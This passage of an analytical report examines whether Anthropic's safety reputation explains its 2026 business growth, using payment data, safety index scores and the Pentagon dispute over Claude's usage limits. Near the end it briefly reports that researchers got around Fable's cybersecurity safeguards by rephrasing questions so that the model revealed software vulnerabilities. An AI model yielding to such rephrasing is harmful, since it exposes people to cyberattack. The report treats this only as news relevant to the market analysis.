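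Part of the rise may come from how Ramp measures it. Kitson's figures for May are 41% for Anthropic and 39% for OpenAI, so both rates rose by nearly seven points in one month. Many businesses may have added a second supplier that month, but a change in Ramp's sample could also have raised both rates. Benaich (2026) warns in *AI adoption in 2026* that such changes can make a series move more than buyers' behaviour did.

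Ramp's customers aren't typical either. The index covers more than 85,000 American businesses, many of them in technology, and misses large corporations that use other expense systems. About half of Ramp's businesses paid for AI in April, while only 19.8% of businesses in a nationally representative Census Bureau survey at about the same time had used AI in the previous two weeks. Ramp also sells tools for controlling costs, so it benefits when customers worry about their AI bills, but that gives it no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI.

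### Why other sources give different shares

In a November 2026 report, Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic's share of companies' spending on models through APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo owns a stake in Anthropic, and the web page with these figures also congratulates Anthropic on its stock-market listing.

Okta sells software that employees use to log in to workplace applications. Its records from more than 20,000 organisations show Anthropic passing OpenAI in business accounts in March 2026 and in monthly active users in April. Okta mentions no stake in which company leads, but its software works with every supplier, so it has reason to stress that companies use several.

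| Source | What it counts | Latest result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Businesses that paid a developer anything in a month | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6% | Free use, purchases outside Ramp, and AI bundled into other products |
| Menlo Ventures | Estimated spending through APIs | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | Subscriptions |
| Okta | Accounts and users that log in to an application | Anthropic ahead of OpenAI since spring | Models that companies reach through cloud providers or hosting services |

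Anthropic's lead is much larger in spending than in adoption because a few companies spend most of the money. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses, about 850 in a sample of 85,000, provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. The median company in the top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median business. Spending share therefore mostly reflects what the heaviest users prefer, unlike the adoption rate, which reflects what everyone else does.

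Combining Menlo's and Ramp's figures implies that the average Anthropic customer spends about 1.6 times as much with Anthropic as the average OpenAI customer spends with OpenAI. This is only a rough estimate, because the two sets of figures cover different businesses. A higher price per token could explain such a gap even if both companies' customers processed the same amount of text.

Google is the hardest supplier to measure. Only 4.5% of Ramp's businesses paid separately for its AI in the spring, but Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) points out that many others get Gemini with their Google office software. Okta found that Microsoft 365 had more than twice as many business accounts as Anthropic and over ten times as many active users, but these figures probably overstate the use of Microsoft's AI because they include many people who never use the AI features.

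Ramp's and Okta's data both show that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the spring of 2026, which makes that result much more believable than it would be from either source alone. The market has therefore changed since Andreessen Horowitz's January survey, which showed a large lead for OpenAI.

### Most customers pay both

In January, about 79% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp also paid OpenAI, and Kharazian concluded that Anthropic was growing mainly as a second supplier. By May, 52% of the businesses that used either company used both. If that figure applies to April's customers, we can calculate how many paid only one of the two.

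| Share of Ramp's businesses | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid Anthropic but not OpenAI | 4% | 12% |
| Paid both | 16% | 23% |
| Paid OpenAI but not Anthropic | 20% | 9% |

The number of businesses paying more than one supplier therefore grew, but so did the number paying Anthropic and not OpenAI. This helps reconcile the January finding that most of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI with another figure Ramp published in May, that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from a different supplier.

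Both findings can be right. In April only about a third of Anthropic's customers were not also paying OpenAI, so the 43% can't all be businesses that had dropped OpenAI. Some may have left a smaller supplier. Others may have moved most of their work to Claude but kept a few ChatGPT subscriptions, and Ramp could count those businesses as both switching and multi-homing.

In October, many businesses were still paying both Anthropic and OpenAI, although Kharazian had thought in January that they might eventually choose one. The two companies' adoption rates added up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid any AI supplier, so at least 28.6% paid both. Those businesses made up at least 64% of Anthropic's customers and at least 70% of OpenAI's.

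The records also allow one fairly direct test of the prediction that trust reduces cancellations. Anthropic did no better than OpenAI in January, when each lost about 4% of its customers. At that monthly rate, 61% would remain after a year. The comparison may be a little unfair to Anthropic, because more of its customers were new, and new customers are usually the most likely to cancel.

OpenAI's adoption rate in Ramp's sample fell by 2.9 points in April, from about 35%. Unless the sample changed, OpenAI lost at least 8% of its customers there that month, about twice its usual churn rate.

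Spending can also shift between Anthropic and OpenAI without customers leaving either company. In October, Anthropic's adoption rate rose by 1.1 percentage points while OpenAI's stayed flat, yet spending on tokens grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and only 0.5% at Anthropic.

### What subscribers and programmers do when a new model appears

The best evidence on how people react to new models comes from individual consumers. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper published in October, uses card payments by 174 million American consumers between January 2021 and April 2026 and excludes purchases by businesses.

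After a year, about 45% of OpenAI's paying customers were still with the company, compared with 30% of Anthropic's and just over 20% of Google's, according to a study reported in Kitson (2026), *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%*. These rates are lower than for many other subscriptions. If trust in a developer's caution made individuals loyal, Anthropic should probably have kept more of its subscribers than OpenAI.

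Customers also switched more often around major releases. When OpenAI or Anthropic released a better model, the proportion of its rival's customers who started paying the releasing company rose by about 25%. The absolute increase may be small. If 2% would normally have started paying in a month, the release would raise that to 2.5%.

Egan and colleagues then built a statistical model of demand that separates people's preference for AI in general from their preference for a particular developer. The preference for a particular developer was much weaker. People who valued OpenAI's products also tended to value Anthropic's, and they increasingly treated the two as substitutes. A 10% price increase cut demand for a service by an estimated 46%. On these estimates, no developer could charge individuals much extra for its brand.

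Individuals appear more loyal in other records. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that subscriptions are "getting stickier", based on PNC Bank data. According to YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, 80.4% of Americans who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude in December 2025 still paid for ChatGPT six months later, compared with 72.5% of those who paid for both. YipitData followed existing subscribers, who were already past the early months when many people cancel, and it may have missed some cancellations.

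Having a second supplier may make it easier to leave the first, which would explain the gap between those two groups. But people who pay for two AI services may also be more willing to try new things.

None of this transfers directly to banks, because a bank may have to repeat a supplier review to switch, while a person can cancel a $20 subscription in a minute. Software developers are a closer comparison, because many choose models for their employers. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), by the economist Andrey Fradkin, used daily records from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can send text to models from many companies. The paper followed three releases between January and April 2025: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

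Demand for each new model levelled off within a few weeks, so developers were quick to try something better. But the releases differed in how much work they took from existing models and how much they added to total use. A successful new Gemini model might therefore take little business from Anthropic if developers use it for jobs they had not given to any model before.

OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and many use it for programming or for chatbots that play fictional characters. Their rate of switching is probably an upper limit for businesses, and a typical business probably switches less.

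A later study of OpenRouter, *State of AI* (2026), covered 100 trillion tokens and found that total demand didn't respond much to price. It suggests that companies with critical tasks will pay high prices, while hobbyists and automated software choose cheaper models, and that many users will pay more for quality or stability. These findings are more favorable to developers that charge high prices than those of the card payment study. They are also harder to interpret, because the most expensive models tend to be the most capable, so people may use them heavily because they value capability rather than because they don't mind the price.

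Stability is the closest thing in that list to safety, but it is a form of reliability, which buyers can measure for themselves.

### How customers can spend nine times as much without being loyal

Anthropic's own accounts seem to show something very different. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile based partly on the amended registration statement, puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as before. In June, before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, used a figure of 140%.

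Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier. Very roughly, then, two-thirds of it came from customers the company already had. Few companies in any industry grow that way, and it is strong evidence that those customers were not dissatisfied.

But net revenue retention measures how much customers spend, while loyalty depends on what they do when they have a good alternative. Suppose a company spent $1 million on Claude and $1 million on GPT last year, and spends $9 million on Claude and $15 million on GPT this year. Anthropic's net revenue retention from that customer is 900%, even though its share of the customer's spending has fallen from 50% to 37.5%.

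A few large accounts can also hide many departures. If ten customers each spent $100,000 last year, and this year eight leave and the other two spend $4.5 million each, net revenue retention is again 900%. Anthropic's revenue is concentrated enough for this to matter. Its five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, and the roughly 11,900 customers that spent at least $100,000 over twelve months provided 74%.

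Much of the increase also comes from growth in the whole market. Menlo estimates that companies' total spending on AI rose 5.4-fold in a year. If a customer's AI budget grew at that rate and Anthropic's share of it stayed the same, net revenue retention for that customer would be 540%. AI agents explain a good deal of this growth. One agent can call a model many times while it reads and edits files and runs tests, so spending can multiply without any new users.

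The gap between 540% and 900% suggests that existing customers gave Anthropic a larger share of their budgets, which fits Menlo's estimate of its rising share. They may have done so because they trusted it more or because its coding tools had improved, but the total doesn't show which.

Contracts are better evidence of how long customers expect to stay. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue was usage-based, much of it from contracts that customers could end at short notice. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, so those commitments would cover less than 11 weeks at that pace. Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion to suppliers of computing.

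The customers' commitments had grown from $10.8 billion in June, so some companies were willing to sign firmer contracts. But the research firm Forrester, in *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, recommends resisting long-term contracts to limit dependence on one vendor. That advice makes sense even for a buyer that trusts Anthropic, because prices keep falling.

### Safety rankings and market share

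If safety attracts customers, the developers with the best safety practices should perhaps have the largest market shares, or at least be gaining share. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the dangers of AI, has experts grade developers in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas.

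Anthropic ranked first with only a C+, scoring 2.66 on a scale where 4.0 is an A. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives scores of 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. The table compares these with the scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and with Menlo's estimates of API spending.

| Developer | Safety score, 2025 | Safety score, 2026 | Spending share, 2025 | Spending share, 2026 |
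|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 1.76 | 2.01 | 21% | 9% |

In both years, the order of the scores matches the order of the shares. With only three companies that isn't much evidence, because the orders would match by chance one time in six. The changes between the two years are evidence against a link, because Google's score improved the most but it lost more than half its share, while Anthropic's score barely moved and it gained the most share.

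The experts may have used slightly different questions in the two years, so small changes in score may mean nothing. But Anthropic's practices can't have improved enough to explain why its adoption rate on Ramp quadrupled in the year to April. Someone who thinks a reputation for safety wins customers could answer that buyers only noticed Anthropic's caution in 2026, or that caution started to matter once companies gave agents access to their files. Both explanations are possible, but they make the prediction much harder to test.

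Safety scores match business adoption less closely at the bottom of the ranking. xAI's score fell from 1.23 to 0.65, an F, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Yet in October xAI, by then SpaceX's AI unit, was gaining business customers faster than any other supplier on Ramp, though it had reached only 6.3% of businesses there.

The index measures practices, not reputation, and few purchasing managers are likely to have read it. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic's customers still bought more, so they either didn't know about this or didn't mind enough to stop.

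### Coding, price and cloud sales

Coding explains Anthropic's rise better than safety does. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Menlo estimates that annual spending on coding agents made by AI developers themselves grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. When PitchBook published its analysis in June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. PitchBook put Claude Code's share of the enterprise coding market at 54%.

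If coding is the main reason for Anthropic's lead, the lead should disappear where people mostly want something else. It does among American consumers, 2.4% of whom paid OpenAI in April, while 0.5% paid Anthropic. OpenAI should also recover when it improves its coding products. According to Kitson, OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic in the third quarter, and Kharazian suggested this might be because OpenAI's latest products appeal to developers. He also mentioned the cost of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable model, and its rules on storing customers' data.

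April 2026 fits this explanation less well. Kharazian wrote that Claude had "gotten worse", with frequent outages, limits on use and growing dissatisfaction with its answers, yet Anthropic's adoption rate rose by 3.8 points that month. Perhaps its reputation helped it win customers despite these problems. Companies may also have decided to buy weeks earlier, and the outages may have been a sign that demand was growing faster than Anthropic could meet it. Engineers who reach Claude's daily limit have a good reason to ask for an OpenAI account as well.

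At least 64% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp also pay OpenAI, which sells agents that do similar work to Claude Code. Safety might be part of what sells coding tools, because a company needs some trust in an agent to let it edit code. But most of these customers would presumably not be paying OpenAI too if they were buying Claude Code because they considered OpenAI unsafe.

Price can't explain why Anthropic gained customers, since Kharazian thought OpenAI's Codex did the same work more cheaply. But price does affect how to interpret Anthropic's share of spending. If a company sends the same amount of text to two developers and one charges twice as much, the more expensive one gets two-thirds of the spending. Open-weight models account for 19% of companies' AI use by Menlo's estimate but 4% of the spending.

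Buyers generally haven't switched to less capable models to save money. The leading developers' most capable models took 69.5% of spending on Ramp in October, slightly more than in September, even as the average price of a token fell by 21% in a month. Anthropic has still lost money to cheaper competition, and it estimates that its own price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. This is hard to reconcile with customers paying a large premium for trust, though they could still be paying a small one.

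Cloud distribution probably helped Anthropic, which got nearly half its revenue through cloud marketplaces in the first half of 2026. Ramp and Okta may miss many of those customers, because a business that buys Claude through Amazon pays Amazon. But distribution can't be enough by itself, since Google sells Gemini through its own cloud service and lost more than half of its spending share in Menlo's estimates.

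### The missing figures for regulated customers

Ramp, Menlo and Okta do not appear to have published developers' market shares for banks, hospitals, insurers or government agencies. The closest evidence is Kharazian's description of the top 1% of spenders as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The finance companies in that group are probably more often young financial-technology companies than established banks.

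He also found that heavy spending on AI had not spread much beyond those sectors. If so, hospitals and public agencies, however loyal, can account for little of Anthropic's growth among Ramp's customers. Large regulated companies outside Ramp may be spending much more, and some could be among the 11,900 customers that each paid Anthropic at least $100,000.

A supplier can lose business for reasons unrelated to safety. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software for lawyers, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Lawyers have strong reasons to care about confidentiality, but Spellbook chooses the model its software uses.

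Ramp and Okta could test the believers' main prediction if they separated their regulated customers from the rest. Suppose OpenAI releases a better model, and within a month Anthropic's share of AI spending falls from 60% to 50% among software companies but only to 57% among banks. The banks might be more loyal, or their supplier reviews might have delayed them from switching. If Anthropic's share among banks also fell to 50% after they had time to finish those reviews, the delay would probably explain the gap. If it stayed near 57%, trust would be a better explanation.

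## The 2026 Pentagon dispute as a test

Payment records show that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the spring of 2026, but not why. A natural experiment, in which an outside event sharply changes one factor, could help researchers estimate that factor's effect without a designed trial. The closest thing to one began in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the American military could use Claude, and the government tried to cut the company off. Customers could see that Anthropic would keep its safety limits even at the risk of losing government business.

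### The two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans were only promises in a contract. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it can't change or switch off a model that the Pentagon has already installed.

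In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and some kinds of surveillance. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

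Most threshold requirements set a minimum level of care, and a supplier that exceeds it loses nothing. Hegseth's rule set a maximum instead, so a developer could now lose the Pentagon's business by keeping too many restrictions.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He added that no company doing business with the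 military could do any business with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In a staff memo that the news site The Information attributed to Amodei, he called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater".

The formal designation, which Anthropic received on March 4, was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

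### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one version of the designation on March 26, and ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. The government first argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a back door, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon "cannot trust" a supplier that had criticised it in the press.

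Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech. She noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here". A week after her August ruling, Michael said the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

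On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the version of the designation that rested on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". But according to the case history in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed this against the conduct of a war and called it a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

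The same court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national-security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the court's full bench to rehear the case. In late November Morse thought the full bench would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Unless it rehears the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, whatever Lin decided about the wider ban.

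The Pentagon's supporters make an argument that might also persuade ordinary businesses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes for the America First Policy Institute that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a buyer faces when an essential supplier "reserves control" over lawful uses of its product. An insurer that builds its claims department around Claude also needs to know that Anthropic won't later forbid part of the work. One buyer could conclude from Anthropic's refusal that the company keeps its word under pressure, while another could conclude that it sometimes says no to customers.

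### What Anthropic lost

The Pentagon agreement was small for Anthropic. It would have brought in at most $50 million every six months, about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic said in its February 26 statement that it had earlier given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That policy probably cost more than the agreement was worth, but it suited the government.

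Anthropic feared much larger losses among other customers. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court in March that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone were at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Across the whole business, he wrote, the government's actions could cost "multiple billions of dollars". That estimate allowed for the possibility that some customers would interpret Hegseth's announcement as broadly as possible and drop Claude altogether.

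Four days before it sued, Anthropic published Amodei's assurance that the "vast majority" of its customers were unaffected. Both statements could be true, since customers may leave because they fear a rule that doesn't apply to them. But Anthropic had reason to play down the damage when reassuring customers and to emphasize it in court, where it had to show that it faced serious harm.

Lin's order documents smaller losses. Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department, Homeland Security and several other agencies had removed Claude, blocked it or told staff to stop using it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). More than 100 enterprise customers contacted Anthropic with fears and doubts about their association with it. Trade groups told the court about ended contracts and frozen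 partnerships, but Lin quotes no amounts.

By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers argued in California that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

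Rao's forecast of billions in losses was never properly tested. Lin blocked the wider ban after less than a month, and government lawyers told her that the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic was "no longer in case", according to Lawfare's notes from the hearing. Anthropic's revenue grew from a yearly rate of about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by about the start of June, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, but a loss of a few hundred million dollars would be too small to see in these figures.

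Anthropic still warned investors in October that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the lawsuits end. Nolan reports that the company expects some customers may delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protections. Such protections, like a discount, cost a supplier something even when the customer stays.

Parts of the government soon wanted Claude back. In April, Anthropic offered selected organisations a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it that month, although NASA had cut off at least some access to Claude after the president's order. These agencies had strong political reasons to stay away, and the model's capability appears to have drawn them back.

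### What consumers could add

Individuals can switch AI apps in minutes, so they could react to the dispute before any company could. In *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues used mobile-app data to estimate that Claude had about 2.5 million daily users in December 2025, before the ban, and ChatGPT had more than 390 million.

A surge in downloads of Claude is weak evidence that people left OpenAI in large numbers. If only 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude in protest at OpenAI's agreement, Claude's daily use would have more than doubled, and OpenAI might hardly have noticed the loss. In YipitData's figures, which span the backlash, fewer than a fifth of the people who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude in December had left six months later.

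New app users also bring in little money. Claude's app earned about 7.6 cents per user per day, so the 3.9 million people in this example would be worth about $108 million a year if they paid as much as existing users did. Anthropic earned more than that on an average day in the third quarter. New users would probably pay less than existing ones, since Cohen and colleagues estimate that over 90% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing.

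Consumers might still matter indirectly, because someone who tries Claude at home in protest may later ask for it or start using it at work.

### What businesses did

The best-known figures on how businesses reacted come from Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, which Kharazian wrote in March. Anthropic's adoption rate among Ramp's customers rose 4.9 percentage points in a month, its largest gain until then. OpenAI's fell 1.5 points, the largest monthly fall Ramp had recorded for any AI developer. Among businesses buying AI for the first time, Anthropic won about 70% of its contests with OpenAI.

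Kharazian linked these figures to the backlash against OpenAI's agreement, but the backlash can explain almost none of the change, because the figures are for February and OpenAI announced the agreement on February 27. The dispute had been in the news since January and might have influenced some buyers before the announcement.

Later figures from Ramp allow a better test. The changes for March can be calculated from the levels and monthly changes Ramp published for February and April, though any revisions to its data would make the results slightly wrong.

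| Month in 2026 | Anthropic's adoption rate | OpenAI's adoption rate | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | +4.9 points | −1.5 points | Dispute in the news; ban and OpenAI's agreement on the 27th |
| March | +6.2 points | +0.8 points | First full month after the ban |
| April | +3.8 points | −2.9 points | Outages and usage limits at Anthropic |

Anthropic grew more in March than in the other two months, as we would expect if some businesses admired its refusal. If its rate would otherwise have risen by 4.9 points again, the extra growth was 1.3 points. If growth would have slowed to April's 3.8 points, the extra was 2.4 points. So at most one or two in every hundred businesses on Ramp started paying Anthropic because of something that happened in March. The cause may not have been the dispute, because Anthropic was also releasing new models and products around that time.

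OpenAI's rate rose in March, when a boycott should have lowered it, since any business with a monthly subscription had time to cancel. The fall in April could be a delayed reaction by companies that needed a few weeks to move their work or had to wait for a contract to end, but it is hard to distinguish from the effect of ordinary competition. Some businesses may also have objected to OpenAI's agreement and added Claude, but kept ChatGPT.

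Even a small gain in large customers could have offset the direct loss. If the dispute cost Anthropic $300 million of Pentagon-related revenue in 2026, about 145 more large customers would replace it, an increase of 1.2%. This estimate is based on the roughly 11,900 customers that spent at least $100,000 in a year, which brought in an average of about $2.1 million each in the first nine months of 2026. A $3 billion loss would have required about 1,450 more. Most of the businesses behind Ramp's adoption rates spend much less than these customers.

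### Ramp's argument about identity

Kharazian argued that performance alone could not explain Anthropic's growth. He thought its coding tool, Claude Code, was roughly comparable to OpenAI's Codex, which was cheaper and did better on some benchmarks. Anthropic was also so short of computing power that it limited customers' usage. In most business software markets, the cheaper of two similar products often wins, yet demand for Claude kept growing. He suggested that Anthropic had become "cool", and that the choice between the two developers might become like the blue and green message bubbles that show who owns an iPhone. He cited the singer Katy Perry and the US senator Brian Schatz, who both started using Claude after the backlash.

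The argument depends on the two coding tools being about equally good, which is hard to establish from benchmarks because engineers who use a tool all day may notice differences that a test misses. In early March, Anthropic announced that its annualized revenue had passed $19 billion and credited the growth partly to heavier use of Claude Code, according to Cryptopolitan's *Anthropic shakes off Pentagon beef as annual revenue surges* (2026). Annualized revenue had been $9 billion in late 2025, so most of that growth came before the ban.

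Most businesses also don't choose the way the comparison suggests. A phone shows either a blue bubble or a green one, but by May about half of the businesses on Ramp that used OpenAI or Anthropic were paying both, so paying for Claude is a poor way to signal identity. OpenAI was also growing faster than Anthropic by the third quarter. If that was because a fashion for Claude faded, then identity cannot provide the lasting advantage that believers in safety reputations expect.

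The idea is more plausible for engineers who pick their own tools at their employer's expense. They could choose Claude partly because of how it reflects on them. Kharazian raised this only as a possibility, but it would explain why a small company with no procurement department might pay more for a similar product.

Even if he is right, identity is different from a reputation for safety. Someone can switch to Claude because they dislike President Trump, or because a celebrity switched, without having any view on how carefully Anthropic tests its models. Political identity can also drive customers away. The president called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", which may have put off some customers just as it attracted others.

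### A comparison that could separate the causes

The dispute gave buyers new evidence about Anthropic's character. At the same time, it made Claude legally riskier to use, gave Anthropic weeks of free publicity, and damaged OpenAI's image among some customers. New models make the dispute's effect even harder to isolate. Cohen and colleagues found that Claude's daily app users grew by 102% around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, when there was no such dispute. They warn that launches overlap with one another and with press coverage, so they can't tell from their figures what caused the growth.

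One way to measure the losses is to compare Pentagon contractors with similar companies that have no federal work. A new model could attract customers in both groups, but only the contractors have reason to fear the ban. Suppose that 20% of each group paid Anthropic in February, and that by the end of March the share had risen to 27% among companies with no federal work but only 22% among contractors. If the two groups would otherwise have grown alike, the ban reduced adoption among contractors by five points. The court rulings allow a further check, because contractors deterred by the ban should have begun to return after Lin's injunction on March 26 and become more cautious again after the appeals ruling in September.

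The effect of admiration for the refusal is harder to separate from the effect of new models, because both the news and the models reached everyone. Timing would help, since few releases coincided with the ban. If sign-ups jumped in the first days of March but not in the days after earlier releases, the dispute would more likely be the cause. Comparing departments could also help, because a better coding model should attract mostly engineers, while admiration should also attract marketing and personnel teams that have little use for Claude Code.

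Ramp could make most of these comparisons by matching its customers to public lists of federal contractors, because it records when businesses pay and can assign much of their AI spending to departments. Kharazian's March article compares only overall totals. Cohen and colleagues, whose data end in December 2025, are unsure whether Anthropic's stance attracts or repels particular groups of customers.

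### Why regulated customers had more to fear

Several of the agencies that acted on the president's order also oversee banks and hospitals, which should have been the most impressed by Anthropic's refusal, according to those who believe that safety pays. The Treasury, which includes the OCC, took steps to remove Claude, as did the SEC and the Department of Health and Human Services.

The president's order applied to agencies' own use and did not require banks or hospitals to drop Claude. But a bank compliance manager who wants a supplier that is easy to defend would have to explain to examiners why the bank relied on a company the Treasury had publicly dropped, a question OpenAI's customers did not face. The fears that more than 100 enterprise customers expressed to Anthropic are consistent with this, but Lin does not report how many of them were regulated or how many left.

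Some of this pressure may outlast Lin's ruling. Her order against the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which dropped Claude in February, does not cover the agency's decisions for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large mortgage companies it controls as conservator. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the appeals ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, so it has reason to stress the harm. If CCIA is right, a cautious contractor should avoid any developer that might quarrel with the government, however safe its models are.

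Regulated customers' purchases are therefore poor evidence of the effect of trust alone in this case. If they bought less from Anthropic than other companies did, fear of their supervisors could explain it. If they bought just as much, trust might have outweighed that fear, or they might have needed the best coding model.

### The political cost and the June export controls

Publicity from the refusal may fade, but Anthropic will keep losing potential revenue from Pentagon contracts it can't bid for. As long as Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule and Anthropic's two limits both remain in place, that work will go to developers that accept the rule. Civilian government buyers have been less insistent, and the General Services Administration dropped a similar demand from its draft contract terms in June.

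Anthropic also warns in its registration statement that it could face disproportionate regulatory action. The most dramatic government action against it since the ban had a different cause. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone.

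Hegseth treated this as vindication, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have removed Anthropic. According to the security news site CyberScoop, however, the government acted because of a report from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, and whose researchers claimed to have got around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Roytburg describes media reports that the researchers made the model reveal software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing their questions.

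The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to add guardrails and classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests). According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to make sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. The reported agreement concerned safeguards against misuse, not surveillance or autonomous weapons. The immediate cause of the controls was therefore an alleged weakness in Anthropic's safety measures, so the weeks without Fable shouldn't be counted as a result of refusing the Pentagon.

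The earlier dispute may still have made the government act faster or more harshly. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other rival models could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling this ability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. If they were right, the government singled Anthropic out, though it might have worried more about Fable because that model was more capable overall. The evidence of political punishment would be stronger if the Commerce Department had received a similar report about an OpenAI model and not acted on it.

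## What happened to sales after safety failures and safety restrictions

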